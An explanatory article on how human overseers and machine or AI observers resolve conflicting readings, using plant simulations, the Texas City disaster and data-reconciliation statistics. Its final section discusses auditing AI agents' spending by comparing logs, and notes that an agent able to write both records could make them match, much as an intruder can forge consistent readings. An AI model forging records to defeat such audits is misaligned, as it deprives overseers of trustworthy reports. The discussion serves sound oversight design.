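# Resolving disagreements over raw observations between AI agents and their human overseers

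## What it means for a human and a machine to disagree about a reading

A reading is the value or category that a person or machine reports for some fact, before anyone judges what it implies. A person who oversees an AI agent or another automated system often has some independent view of the process it runs, and may report a different reading from the system's for a tank level, a test result or a mark on a scan. The person must then work out what has gone wrong before deciding what to do. Chemical plants provide the simplest examples, because a level or a flow is a single number and engineers understand the physics behind it well.

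*Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict* (Wen, 2023), a doctoral thesis in engineering, uses a computer to simulate a disagreement over the oil level in a vessel that separates crude oil from gas. The oil should be half a metre deep. An operator looks at a tube gauge on the side of the vessel and finds the level normal, but the control system relies on a pressure transmitter, whose reading has climbed for a hundred seconds and set off an alarm. The vessel may overflow if the operator wrongly ignores the alarm, or run low if the controller wrongly cuts the inflow.

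### Observation, interpretation and action

The operator and the controller in this example disagree about what the level is. *Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (Wen, 2023), a short paper from the same line of research, defines human-AI conflict as a difference in observation, interpretation or action, so theirs is an observation conflict. Suppose instead that both read 0.54 m. If the controller's logic classes this as a fault and the operator attributes it to an ordinary surge, they have an interpretation conflict. If the controller then closes the inlet valve while the operator opens it, they have an action conflict. A conflict often runs through all three stages, but it can also start at interpretation, or directly at action when one party provokes it.

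Wen uses "AI" broadly enough to include a sensor, a controller and an actuator (the part that moves the valve), since together they perceive, process and act. Most of the experiments below therefore involve quite simple machines.

Compromise makes little sense when a human and a machine disagree about an observation such as a tank level. If both mean the same tank at the same moment, at most one of two different values is correct, and possibly neither is. The value halfway between them may be a level that the oil never had. By contrast, *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on human-AI conflict, is mainly concerned with "reasonable disagreements", in which both sides can justify their analysis and may need to compromise.

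In practice, the stages are hard to distinguish from the outside. Wen's thesis measures an interpretation conflict by the distance between two lists of probabilities, one for the machine's interpretation of the situation and one for the human's. But the operator sees only the process values on the screen, and Wen concedes that these alone do not reveal an interpretation conflict. A logic error in the controller can make the level swing in much the same way as a bad sensor does.

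### Four suspects

When two readings of the same fact differ, the fault may lie with the human, the AI, the sensor or the assumptions about the situation used to turn a raw signal into a reading. Each reading comes at the end of a channel, meaning the whole path from the fact to the report, including the instrument, transmission, display and observer. In the example, the operator's channel includes the tube gauge as well as the operator's eyes, so a clogged tube would make the "human" reading wrong however carefully the operator read the gauge.

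Sensors fail in ways engineers know well. A short circuit sends the reading to zero and an open circuit sends it off the scale. A stuck sensor repeats an old value, a biased one is off by a constant amount, and a drifting one is off by an amount that changes. People misread scales, look at the wrong gauge or enter a wrong number. In one of Wen's later simulations, the operator reads the level 0.2 m too low for ten seconds and then recovers, which is probably a realistic example of a slip.

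An AI that reads a dial through a camera, rather than receiving a number over a wire, can misread it just as a person can. *Lost in Motion* (Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues, 2026) tested two Google models (Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking) on 54 videos of moving gauges. The gauges were a round dial, a linear scale and a Vernier scale, which uses two sliding scales for fine measurement. To pass, a model needed a normalised average error of no more than 5% and a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true readings. Only GPT-5.4 Thinking passed, and only in two settings of the linear gauge. All four models read the clock in the video almost perfectly, so they had not simply lost track of the time. Some runs produced a flat line, repeating the same value while the pointer moved, and others alternated between flat stretches and jumps.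 The models were tested without further training, and later or specially trained ones may well do better. The errors still matter here because a flat line from an AI observer looks exactly like one from a stuck sensor.

The assumed model is the cause of disagreement that people most easily overlook, because it can be wrong even when no equipment is broken. A pressure transmitter measures the pressure of the liquid above it, and someone has to divide that by the liquid's density to get a height. DwyerOmega's *Level measurement applications*, an instrument maker's reference page, puts the accuracy of this method at better than 1%, provided that the density stays constant. Wen's simulation assumes that the crude oil is as dense as water. If the oil were 85% as dense, a working transmitter calibrated for water would show 0.425 m when the oil stood at 0.50 m. An operator looking at the tube would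 report a 7.5 cm disagreement, and a technician who took the transmitter apart would find no fault.

In March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a 170-foot tower during startup, and the liquid that escaped caught fire and exploded. The tower's level transmitter covered only about five feet near the bottom. According to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB)'s *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the transmitter reading fell from 97% to 78% of its range in the hours before the explosion, while the liquid rose to 158 feet. The operator at the control board believed the reading and thought it normal for the level to drop as the tower heated up. Gurung, Jayadeep and colleagues (2020) explain in *Texas City Refinery explosion* that the transmitter was a displacer, which infers level from the buoyant force on a body hanging in the liquid, and that its calibration did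 not match the density of the fluid in the tower. Once liquid completely covers the body, the force depends only on density, so the reading falls as the liquid warms and becomes less dense, whatever its level. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* adds that the calibration came from data sheets that had probably not been updated since 1975.

A disagreement between observers is a nuisance, but it at least gives the operator a reason to check. At Texas City nobody disagreed about the level, which was part of the trouble. An outside operator should have been able to check it by eye through a sight glass, but residue had made the glass unreadable for several years. The board operator knew this and so did not ask anyone to look. Investigators worked out the true levels only afterwards.

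### Random error and gross error

Even a competent observer and a working instrument will rarely report exactly the same number. If an operator or a transmitter reads a steady level ten times, the readings will scatter by a few millimetres. This small scatter is called random error. A gross error is too large to be random scatter, and it comes from a bias, a failure, a misreading or a wrong model.

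The standard deviation, usually written σ, measures how widely readings scatter around their average. It is calculated by squaring each reading's distance from the average, averaging the squares and taking the square root. When the readings follow a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve, about 68% fall within one standard deviation of the average, about 95% within two and about 99.7% within three.

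The engineer uses these figures in a significance test to decide whether random error could plausibly explain an observation. The engineer first supposes that nothing is wrong, then calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one on the screen. A gross error is the better explanation if chance would do this only once in several hundred comparisons, but a difference that would arise by chance one time in three is hardly evidence of anything. A significant result rules out chance, within the limits of the test, but doesn't eliminate any of the four suspects.

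### One difference, four unknowns

Wen measures an observation conflict by subtraction. Write M for the machine's reading, H for the human's reading and d for the difference between them:

d = M − H

Wen then splits each reading into a normal value N, which both observers would report if nothing had gone wrong, and whatever has been added to it. On the machine's side the additions are a sensor fault s and a cyberattack c. On the human's side they are human error h and sabotage b. So M = N + s + c and H = N + h + b, and the subtraction gives

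d = s + c − h − b

The algebra is correct, and it shows why the difference alone cannot identify the source of the error. Suppose the transmitter shows 0.54 m and the operator reads 0.50 m, so d is 0.04 m. The transmitter may be reading 4 cm too high, the operator may be reading 4 cm too low, or an intruder may have added 4 cm to the signal. The transmitter may also be 10 cm too high and the operator 6 cm too high, in which case both errors are larger than the difference between the readings. Three of the four unknowns can take any value, and some value of the fourth will still give the observed difference. Statisticians say that such a problem lacks identifiability, meaning that the available data are not enough to determine where the error came from.

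Collecting more of the same data does not help by itself. All four unknowns can change from second to second, so each new pair of readings adds one equation and four more unknowns. Assuming that each kind of error follows its own pattern over time, such as slow drift and intermittent human slips, looks unpromising as a general solution, because Wen's list of causes includes very different events that leave the same trace in the machine's reading.

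| Trace in the machine's reading | Sensor fault | Cyberattack | Human error | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops to zero | Short circuit | False data | Mistaken stop | Forced stop |
| Stays at an old value | Stuck sensor | False data | Wrong input | Physical destruction |
| Off by a constant amount | Bias | False data or a changed setpoint | Mistaken input | Malicious change of parameters |
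| Off by a changing amount | Drift | False data | Mistaken input | Physical destruction |

The list also does not fit the equation well. The equation places human error and sabotage entirely in H, the human's side, but both can also appear in M, as when a technician connects a transmitter wrongly or a saboteur alters its settings. The sign of the difference therefore does not identify the cause either. A positive d does not mean that the machine's reading is too high, and even if it is, a person may have caused the error.

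The equation has no separate terms for two possible causes, an AI misreading a good gauge and a wrong assumed density. Wen does not distinguish the first from a failed sensor. That is harmless when the "AI" is a controller wired to a transmitter, but it would matter a great deal for the models Fu and colleagues tested, which read from camera images. Adding both terms to the machine's side would give the equation six unknowns instead of four.

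The normal value N also cancels in the subtraction, so nobody needs to know the true level to calculate d. But any error common to both readings cancels too. If the operator and the controller rely on the same bad transmitter, d will be close to zero however far the level has strayed.

### The simulated separator

Wen's simulation shows what these limits mean in a working system. The vessel is one metre tall, with a cross-section of one square metre, and the oil should stand at 0.50 m with a standard deviation of 0.01 m. The human reads the tube gauge, the controller reads a differential pressure transmitter, and both can move the same valve. During the 3,000 simulated seconds, Wen adds a steadily growing error three times, each time to set off a conflict.

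In the conflict described at the start, the transmitter reading begins to rise at 500 seconds and triggers an alarm at 600, while the operator still reads a normal level on the tube. The operator suspects that sand in the crude oil has contaminated the transmitter, and at 800 seconds switches on a device that flushes it. The reading starts to fall and is back to normal at 900 seconds. The operator never touches the control valve, so the disagreement remains about what was observed.

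At 1,200 seconds the transmitter reading starts to fall, and it passes the alarm limit at 1,300. This time the operator also sees the level falling, but by a clearly different amount, and an inspection finds no failure. The controller opens the valve wider while the operator tries to hold it back. At 1,600 seconds the operator finds that the transmitter is giving wrong numbers and resets it, and the level returns to normal by 1,700.

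In the last conflict, the transmitter reading starts rising at 2,000 seconds and sets off an alarm at 2,060, but the operator sees the level falling. An inspection again finds nothing. For more than seven minutes, the controller keeps closing the valve and the operator keeps opening it. By 2,500 seconds, the transmitter reading is 0.72 m and the operator's is 0.42 m. The valve then breaks and swings fully open, and the vessel overflows at 2,520 seconds.

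A standard industrial controller stood in for the machine and a simpler one for the human; no person or learning system took part. Wen scripted when the operator finds the cause, so the times don't measure how quickly real operators solve such problems.

The more serious limitation is that the simulation in effect treats the human's reading as the truth, so the transmitter is assumed to be at fault before the run begins. In Wen's account of the opening conflict, the real level was in the normal range throughout, as the operator read it. Wen leaves human error out of this simulation on the grounds that it is hard to predict and quantify. He acknowledges that human readings are less accurate in practice, but considers the difference too small to matter beside a large fault.

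This hides the possibility that a different fault produced the same readings. Suppose residue has blocked the tube gauge, so it keeps showing 0.50 m while the oil rises. Between 500 and 800 seconds, the operator sees a steady level in the tube, the controller receives a rising level from the transmitter, and d takes the same values as before. An operator who reasons as Wen's operator does will blame sand and flush a working transmitter while the vessel fills. Residue did foul the sight glass at Texas City, though there it made the level unreadable and did not produce a false reading.

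The flush identified the transmitter as the source of the opening conflict. Flushing removes sand from the transmitter and should not affect the operator's eyesight or the tube, so when the disagreement faded afterwards, the operator had good reason to blame the transmitter. Comparing the readings over the previous 200 seconds had not given the operator that reason. The reset at 1,600 seconds is weaker evidence of the same kind, because restarting a device can clear several kinds of trouble at once. Even a flush can mislead if the fault happens to clear by itself at the same moment, and Wen's table of remedies includes automatic recovery from unknown causes.

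The vessel overflowed because the valve broke and let the oil in, so the overflow does not show that the transmitter had been right about a rising level. At the stated maximum inflow of one cubic metre per second, a vessel of this size could have filled within the last twenty seconds from either 0.42 m or 0.72 m. Someone who knew only that it had overflowed could not tell which observer had been correct.

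### How large a difference should count

An operator also needs to know when a difference deserves attention. Wen defines an observation conflict as a d larger than one standard deviation in either direction, which is one centimetre for the separator. Wen reasons that about 68% of ordinary differences fall inside that limit. That leaves about 32% outside it when nothing is wrong, or roughly 228 false flags in a twelve-hour shift with one comparison a minute.

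That figure depends on the difference having a standard deviation of one centimetre, as it does in Wen's calculation, where the machine's reading is fixed and only the human's varies. If instead both readings vary independently, each with a standard deviation of one centimetre, the squares of the standard deviations add, so the difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 1 cm, or about 1.4 cm. The same limit then flags about 48% of fault-free comparisons.

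A further problem is that Wen takes the one-centimetre limit from the ordinary variation of the level around its setpoint. When the oil rises by a centimetre, both observers should see it rise, so the movement cancels in the subtraction. The scatter in d depends on how accurately the two observers read the level, which has to be measured separately by comparing their readings over a period when both are known to be working. With a very good transmitter and a very good operator, a one-centimetre limit might produce almost no false flags.

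Wen grants that the limit "may be relatively strict" and sees an advantage in it, since it gives warning of a conflict before the process leaves its normal range. A stricter limit does detect a small bias more often. If the transmitter has a constant bias of 2 cm and the difference has a standard deviation of 1 cm, a single comparison will exceed a one-centimetre limit about 84% of the time and a three-centimetre limit only about 16% of the time. The wider limit, however, raises a false flag in only 0.27% of comparisons, or about two in the same twelve-hour shift. In the separator, the earlier warning also helps very little. In the last conflict the readings were already 2 cm apart at 2,030 seconds and 4 cm apart at 2,060, so a three-centimetre limit would have responded at most half a minute later, more than seven minutes before the valve broke. The stricter limit's extra false flags are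 a drawback because, according to the thesis, operators regard floods of alarms as a nuisance and may respond to them differently from the controller.

Averaging would be a better way to gain sensitivity. The average of nine independent differences has a third of the standard deviation of one, so a one-centimetre limit on the average is three standard deviations. That limit would give the low false-alarm rate of 0.27% and still catch a 2 cm bias almost every time. But the errors have to be independent. If an operator reads the tube nine times from the same bad angle, the readings share an error that averaging doesn't reduce.

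### From measuring a conflict to resolving it

Wen uses the difference, d, to calculate a conflict probability, a severity and a risk, which is the product of the two. In the separator's last conflict, the probability reaches 1.00 by 2,080 seconds, when the readings are 5 cm apart and the risk is 0.77. These scores may help an operator decide how urgently to act. However, for a given vessel with fixed settings, all three are calculated from d alone, so they don't identify the source of the difference. The scores are the same whether the transmitter reads 5 cm high or the operator reads 5 cm low.

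The thesis makes one attempt to tell causes apart by size, proposing that operators treat a conflict as a fault while its probability is below 0.5 and as a possible cyberattack otherwise. In a simulated chemical reactor, where an attack on the actuator began at 200 seconds, the probability reached 0.5 at 257 seconds. But the probability here depends on how far the control input has moved from its usual value, and a serious mechanical fault can move it as far as an intruder can. Wen also writes that a biased sensor may produce the same steady deviation as an altered setpoint, and suggests trying the remedies for a fault before those for an attack. That advice seems sounder than the threshold because, like the flush, it relies on changing one thing and watching what happens.

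There is still little research on how to settle such conflicts. Matthews and colleagues note that operators of conventional automation commonly neglect the machine and fall back on their own judgement, which can produce errors where the machine performs better. In *A risk-based model for human-artificial intelligence conflict resolution in process systems*, Wen and Khan (2024) reinterpret for AI the ways people conventionally resolve conflicts with one another, and use a mathematical model of conflict risk to find the strategies that minimise it. Their example is again a two-phase separator. The earlier thesis mostly offered a measure of how bad the disagreement was and a list of repairs, and this paper adds a basis for choosing a response. An operator can sometimes lower the risk without knowing which reading is faulty, for instance by stopping the inflow until someone has checked the level.

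Wen's shorter paper also suggests adjudication, in which the two sides hand the dispute to a human outside the human-AI system. If that person saw only the same two readings, they would have the same equation with four unknowns, so they would also need a new measurement or some knowledge of the process that ties the level to other quantities.

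## Finding a wrong measurement with balance equations

Plants rarely have a spare instrument for every flow and level, so engineers check the instruments they have against conservation laws. Material that enters a vessel must leave it, stay in it or react. An engineer who knows the flows in and out can calculate how the contents should have changed and compare the result with the level an operator or transmitter reports.

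In the separator example, the transmitter shows 0.54 m and the operator reads 0.50 m. The vessel has a cross-section of one square metre, so the level can rise 4 cm only if 0.04 cubic metres more oil has entered than left. Suppose both observers agreed on 0.50 m ten minutes ago, and the flow meters have since recorded a net inflow of 0.04 cubic metres, with a standard deviation of 0.01. This supports the transmitter, because the operator can be right only if the flow meters are wrong by four standard deviations. The check becomes less reliable over time, however, because flow meter errors accumulate. An inlet meter that reads 0.1 litres per second too high adds 36 cm to the calculated level in an hour.

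The textbook chapter *Data Reconciliation* describes a balance as a comparison between two estimates of the true value, one measured directly and one calculated from the other measurements. The comparison requires redundancy, meaning enough other measurements and equations to estimate a quantity without using its own sensor.

### Adjusting the measurements to fit the balances

Suppose an inlet meter on a pipe reads 102 tonnes an hour with a standard deviation of 1, and an outlet meter on the same pipe reads 96 with a standard deviation of 2. In steady operation the two flows must be equal. Weighting each reading by the inverse of its variance (the standard deviation squared) gives more weight to the inlet meter, which is more precise. The resulting estimate of the shared flow is 100.8 tonnes an hour, which lowers the inlet reading by 1.2 and raises the outlet reading by 4.8.

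This method, which engineers call data reconciliation, adjusts measurements as little as possible to satisfy known equations. It makes sense if both errors are random. Here the gap of 6 is about 2.7 times its standard deviation of √5, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. One meter probably has a gross error, in which case 100.8 is likely to be less accurate than the good meter's reading. Greg Stanley and Associates' *A Guide to Data Reconciliation* gives the same general warning and recommends looking for gross errors before relying on reconciled values.

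A real plant has many meters and many balances, so engineers write the problem with matrices. Tamhane and Mah (1985), in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, set out the standard version. Let y be the list of measured values, x the list of true values and e the list of errors:

y = x + e

The matrix V holds the variance of each measurement on its diagonal. Its other entries show how far the errors of two measurements tend to move together, and they are zero if the errors are independent. The balances take the form

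B x = c

Each row of B is one balance and each column belongs to one measurement. In a simple mass balance without a chemical reaction, the entry is +1 for a flow into the unit, −1 for a flow out of it and 0 for a flow that doesn't touch it, and c is zero. The measured values will not satisfy these equations exactly, and the imbalances, w = By − c, are the differences that remain.

Reconciliation finds the values of x that satisfy the balances and make the weighted sum of squares

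(y − x)ᵀ V⁻¹ (y − x)

as small as possible. The superscript T swaps rows and columns, and V⁻¹ is the inverse of V. With independent errors, the expression is just each adjustment squared, divided by that meter's variance and added up. A standard calculus technique, the method of Lagrange multipliers, shows that the best adjustment has the form y − x = VBᵀλ, where λ is a list of unknown numbers, one for each balance. Substituting this into Bx = c gives λ = (BVBᵀ)⁻¹w, so the reconciled values are

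x̂ = y − V Bᵀ (B V Bᵀ)⁻¹ w

The last part of the formula is easiest to read from right to left. It takes the imbalances, scales them by their usual scatter, passes them back to the measurements in each balance, and gives larger adjustments to the less precise meters.

Engineers can often eliminate an unmetered flow by treating the two units that its pipe connects as one. Each elimination usually leaves one fewer balance. Reconciliation can improve the data considerably when enough balances remain. Greg Stanley and Associates summarise a 1976 simulation by Mah, Stanley and Downing of a network with 32 units and 61 streams, in which reconciliation cut the total error by 42% to 60%.

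### Three tests for a gross error

If no gross error is present and the equations are right, the imbalances come only from random measurement errors. The covariance matrix of the imbalances is then BVBᵀ. Engineers use this fact in three tests.

The global test asks whether anything is wrong at all. It combines all the imbalances into a single number:

χ² = wᵀ (B V Bᵀ)⁻¹ w

χ² is also the smallest weighted sum of squares that reconciliation could achieve, so a large value means even the best adjustment had to move the measurements a long way. When the errors are normally distributed, χ² follows the chi-squared distribution, whose shape depends on the number of balances. For three balances, it exceeds 7.815 by chance only 5% of the time.

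The nodal test is used to find which balance fails at the plant's nodes, which are its units and junctions. It divides each imbalance by its standard deviation, the square root of the matching diagonal entry of BVBᵀ. An engineer can run the test before reconciling anything. Its weakness is that two errors in the same balance can cancel, for example when one inlet meter reads 5 too high and another reads 5 too low.

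The measurement test looks for the instrument. It divides each meter's adjustment by the standard deviation that the adjustment would have from random error alone:

zⱼ = (x̂ⱼ − yⱼ) / sⱼ

If the errors are independent, sⱼ² is the diagonal entry for meter j in the matrix VBᵀ(BVBᵀ)⁻¹BV. Tamhane and Mah prefer this test because it applies directly to the measurements and has the greatest power to detect a single gross error.

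A plant with many meters runs many such tests at once, and each can raise a false alarm. Four independent tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm about 19% of the time. The engineer therefore sets a higher limit for each test, so that the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. For four meters, this limit is 2.491 standard deviations.

When a global test fails, engineers often delete suspect meters one at a time. They recalculate χ² without one meter's reading and check whether the remaining measurements agree. Deleting a meter uses up one balance, so the limit for χ² also falls, from 7.815 to 5.992 when three balances become two.

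### A worked example with four streams

Tamhane and Mah apply all three tests to a small example from 1965. Two streams enter a process unit and two leave it. Each stream contains the same three chemical components in known proportions, and no reaction takes place. Flows are in thousands of pound-moles per hour, which measure the number of molecules rather than their weight.

| Stream | Direction | Share of components 1, 2 and 3 | Measured flow | Standard deviation |
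|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In | 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.1858 | 0.017 |
| 2 | In | 60%, 10%, 30% | 4.7935 | 0.050 |
| 3 | Out | 20%, 20%, 60% | 1.2295 | 0.024 |
| 4 | Out | 70%, 10%, 20% | 3.8800 | 0.200 |

Each component must balance separately. For component 1 the equation is 0.1x₁ + 0.6x₂ − 0.2x₃ − 0.7x₄ = 0, and the other two have the same form. The measured flows give imbalances of −0.0672, −0.0059 and −0.0571, which means slightly more of each component is recorded leaving than entering.

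The global statistic is 8.455, which exceeds 7.815, so random error is an unlikely explanation. The measurement test and the one-at-a-time deletions give the following results. A positive adjustment means the reconciled flow is higher than the meter's reading.

| Meter | Reconciled flow | Adjustment | Measurement statistic (limit 2.491) | Global statistic without this meter (limit 5.992) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
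| 1 | 0.1676 | −0.018 | −1.08 | 7.295 |
| 2 | 4.8593 | +0.066 | 2.73 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 1.1730 | −0.057 | −2.62 | 1.570 |
| 4 | 3.8538 | −0.026 | −0.13 | 8.437 |

Meters 2 and 3 both exceed the limit in the measurement test, and deleting either one makes the remaining data agree. These results are not separate evidence, because when errors are independent, deleting a meter always lowers the global statistic by the square of that meter's measurement statistic. The two methods must therefore rank the suspect meters in the same order.

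The nodal test detects no error. Its statistics are 0.47, 0.24 and 1.26, well below the limit of about 2.39 for three tests. This is probably because meter 4 is very imprecise. Its scatter accounts for about 95% of the expected variance in the first balance, 63% in the second and 79% in the third, so an error elsewhere has to be large to stand out. Tamhane and Mah instead attribute the result to errors in meters 2 and 3 that approximately cancel. But meter 2 seems to read too low, which reduces the recorded inflow, and meter 3 seems to read too high, which increases the recorded outflow, so both errors push every balance in the same direction.

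Deleting meters in pairs gives a misleading answer. Two deletions leave only one balance, and the limit becomes 3.843.

| Meters deleted | Global statistic |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.552 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.147 |
| 1 and 4 | 7.273 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.802 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.343 |
| 3 and 4 | 1.440 |

An engineer who picked the pair with the lowest statistic would conclude that meters 1 and 3 were wrong and meter 2 was right. But deleting meter 1 alone hardly helped, and meter 2 had the largest measurement statistic.

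The three balances hold only when the four flows are in the proportions 1, 29, 7 and 23, so the flow in stream 1 determines the other three. Each meter therefore gives a separate estimate of that flow. The estimates, with their standard deviations, are 0.186 ± 0.017 from meter 1, 0.1653 ± 0.0017 from meter 2, 0.1756 ± 0.0034 from meter 3, and 0.169 ± 0.009 from meter 4. Meters 2 and 3, the two precise ones, disagree by 2.7 standard deviations, and the other two are too imprecise to show which is wrong. Any deletion that includes meter 2 or meter 3 removes the disagreement. Deleting meters 1 and 3 scores best only because the estimates from the remaining two, meters 2 and 4, happen to be the closest together.

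Tamhane and Mah conclude that meters 2 and 3 are both suspect, and leave the final decision to an engineer with other information about the plant. They also recalculate the flows without those two meters. The article prints 4.6242 and 1.0201 for streams 2 and 3, but these values do not satisfy the balances; the correct results are 4.995 and 1.206. Compared with these, meter 2 reads low by four of its standard deviations and meter 3 reads high by only one, which would suggest that only meter 2 is faulty. This evidence is weak, however, because without meters 2 and 3 the estimate for stream 2 has a standard deviation of about 0.22, which is larger than the error it is supposed to reveal.

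If total flow had been the only balance, all four meters would have had the same measurement statistic, and the test could not have narrowed the list.

### When the assumptions are wrong

All three tests assume that the engineer knows how much each meter's readings ordinarily scatter. If the true standard deviations in the four-stream example were twice the stated ones, the global statistic would fall from 8.455 to 2.1 and the test would not indicate a fault. If they were half as large, it would rise to 34. Plants can estimate standard deviations from past readings, but successive readings usually have related errors, which makes the estimates less reliable. In other fields, there may be no published figures to use. *Reconciling European Electricity Data with Diffusion Priors Learned from Observations Alone* (2026) applies reconciliation to the power flows reported by Europe's grid operators,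 none of which documents the uncertainty of its data. In any given hour, a zone's reported generation and imports differ from its reported consumption and exports, sometimes by thousands of megawatts, and without those uncertainties it is hard to say which gaps are unusual.

The basic equations also assume a steady state. While a tank is filling, more flows in than out, and a test that ignores this will flag a good meter as faulty. If the tank has a level gauge, the engineer can treat the change in its contents as one more flow. For quantities that change slowly, Greg Stanley and Associates describe methods that combine the balances with readings from successive periods. They also note that engineers often average readings before reconciling them, which can hide a stuck sensor. A stuck sensor is easier to catch in the raw readings, where the scatter drops to almost zero. The same check would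 catch the flat lines that some AI models produced when reading gauges from video.

Having several gross errors at once is a more serious problem. Least squares penalises large adjustments heavily, so it spreads a gross error over neighbouring meters, which engineers call smearing. Smearing makes good meters look bad, and with enough bad meters the reconciled values may agree with none of the good ones.

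Finally, the equations themselves may be wrong. Suppose fluid leaks from the pipe of stream 2 after the meter. The meter is correct, but less fluid reaches the unit than the meter records. Because the leaking fluid has the composition of stream 2, the leak causes exactly the same three imbalances as a meter that reads too high, so no test on these balances can tell the two apart. In the four-stream data the imbalances have the opposite sign, so a leak there cannot explain them, but an unrecorded feed joining the pipe after the meter could. A technician would need to inspect the pipe, or clamp a second meter onto it, before replacing the first one.

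A leak from the unit itself is sometimes easier to recognise, because it may produce a pattern that no single faulty meter could. One procedure for simple flow networks attributes a failed balance to a leak or a deposit if it cannot trace the failure to a stream measurement. But Tamhane and Mah think that, in general, bad meters can be distinguished from bad equations only under very restrictive assumptions.

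The balance equations can be wrong even when nothing is leaking. The four-stream example treats the composition of each stream as exactly known. If stream 2 were 59% component 1 and 31% component 3, instead of 60% and 30%, the same readings would give a global statistic of about 3.6 and no reason to suspect any of the four meters. An error of one percentage point in a laboratory analysis can therefore make a working meter look faulty. Assuming the wrong density for the oil in a tank is the same kind of mistake.

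Leaving out an equation can also hide an error. In a second example, an ammonia plant, Tamhane and Mah find a global statistic of 15.78, and the evidence points to a hydrogen meter on the feed. The full model includes equations that require both parts of a split gas stream to have the same composition. Without these equations, the statistic drops to 0.08 and the data pass all three tests. The only sign of trouble is a reconciled hydrogen flow of −4.18 moles per second out of one pipe, since a stream leaving the plant cannot carry a negative amount of hydrogen.

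Physical limits of this kind can also help identify which of two meters is wrong. In the same ammonia plant, deleting either of two hydrogen meters lowers the global statistic from 15.78 to 0.29, so the balances alone cannot show which one is faulty. But if the feed meter were right and the other wrong, the hydrogen flow at the other meter would have to be −273 moles per second. A flow cannot be negative, so the feed meter is the suspect. The standard formula does not include limits such as "no flow is below zero", so engineers must either check the results afterwards or use a numerical method that enforces the limits from the start.

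### Methods that resist bad readings

Robust estimators reduce smearing by limiting how much influence a large error can have. Write ε for the difference between a measurement and its reconciled value, in standard deviations. Least squares adds up ½ε², and the pull of each measurement on the result is proportional to ε, without limit. One alternative, which takes its name from the Cauchy distribution, adds up

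(c²/2) ln(1 + ε²/c²)

with c set to about 2.38. For small errors this behaves almost like least squares. For larger ones the pull is ε / (1 + ε²/c²), which peaks at c and then declines. A reading ten standard deviations away pulls on the result with a force of 0.54, less than the 0.85 of a reading only one standard deviation away. The method in effect stops listening to a meter that is far out of line with the others.

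*Theory and practice of simultaneous data reconciliation and gross error detection* (Özyurt and Pike, 2004) compared eight methods on simulated data from several plants, including the four-stream one. About a tenth of the measurements were given gross errors of 10% to 100% of the true value. In 506 runs with 213 gross errors, ordinary least squares detected 93% of the errors but wrongly flagged 0.64 good meters per run. The Cauchy method detected 89% and wrongly flagged 0.29. It also removed 77.5% of the total measurement error on average, compared with 67.6% for least squares. Half of the ordinary noise in these simulations came from a Cauchy distribution, which has more extreme values than the bell curve, and this probably favoured the robust methods.

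Least squares did much worse on a network of 28 steam flows with 12 balances, where a quarter of the measurements, about seven per run, had gross errors. It correctly identified five of the bad meters but also flagged between seven and eight good ones, so an operator who acted on its list would have inspected more working meters than broken ones. The Cauchy method reduced the false alarms to 2.3 per run. A method that repeats the measurement test and re-solves the problem several times reduced them to 1.4, but missed slightly more of the real errors.

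The methods disagreed on real data. Özyurt and Pike used 43 measurements from a working sulphuric acid plant in Louisiana and found between 3 and 16 gross errors in one period, depending on the method and the threshold. Whatever formula they use, robust methods fail when half of the measurements are bad, because nothing in the data identifies the good half. In a plant with four meters, two failures are enough to reach this limit.

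### An oil field with three observers for each well

*Flow Fusion* (Sjulstad, Monteiro and Grimstad, 2024) describes a reconciliation system running on an oil field off Norway. Each well has three sources for its oil flow: a physical meter, a physics-based simulation, and a machine-learning model trained on past production. The system reconciles their daily averages and applies the measurement test. The setting resembles a disagreement between an AI and another observer because one source is a learned model.

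In spring 2021, the physics simulation for one well repeatedly gave zero flow while the well was open and producing. The test flagged the simulation but also the other two sources, because the false zeros had pulled the reconciled value away from them. An extra rule fixed this by removing any source that shows very little flow from a well that should be producing more. With the simulation removed, the reconciled flow followed the two working sources.

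In a harder case from November 2022, the test again flagged all three sources, with statistics of 8.7 for the physics simulation, 4.1 for the physical meter and 5.1 for the machine-learning model. The field used significance levels between 0.01 and 0.0001, depending on the type of source, and all three statistics exceeded even the strictest limit, about 3.9. The simulation had the highest statistic, and engineers later learned that it was at fault because the well had moved outside the conditions the simulation covered. At the time, the system did not act on the ranking, and all three sources stayed in the calculation.

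The machine-learning model was wrong in January 2023, when a well entered a range that its training data hardly covered. The test correctly flagged only that model, but a day late, and it missed the error on the days before and after. Sjulstad and colleagues attribute the delay and the misses to the strict thresholds they had chosen to limit false alarms. They had also agreed with the field's engineers to be cautious about removing measurements automatically, which seems reasonable given how often the test flagged working sources. These are selected examples, and the paper does not establish whether the method improves results across the field.

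### Balances in an AI agent's work

Many of the figures an AI agent handles in orders, budgets or designs must also agree with other figures, even though they are not flow measurements. In a warehouse, as in the tank balance, the opening stock plus deliveries minus shipments must equal the closing stock. If an agent reports 480 shipped items and a clerk's count of the shelves implies 500, either one of them has made a mistake or 20 items have gone missing, which corresponds to a leak in the tank.

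The statistics are simpler for counts, which have little or no random scatter, so in principle any mismatch needs an explanation. Most of the difficulty lies in timing and definitions, such as goods that have left one record but not yet entered the next. *Data Engineering Patterns for Cross-System Reconciliation in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) attributes persistent gaps between purchase orders and warehouse counts to different teams buying different systems at different times as companies grow. An overseer who blames the agent for every such gap will usually be wrong.

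Two logs of the same activity should also agree. Acharya (2026), in *The Two-Ledger Model*, proposes checking what a company's AI agents spend by recording and pricing every call to a language model as it happens, then comparing the total with the provider's invoice. Any difference is either a billing error or spending that bypassed the log. In a simulation with known answers, the difference matched the hidden spending to within 0.24 percentage points, and the comparison also flagged errors that Acharya had planted in the invoices. A real company's records would be messier than the simulated data. The check works because the log and the invoice come from different parties. If the agent could write both, their agreement would prove little because it could make them match, just as an intruder who knows a plant's equations can forge readings that satisfy them.

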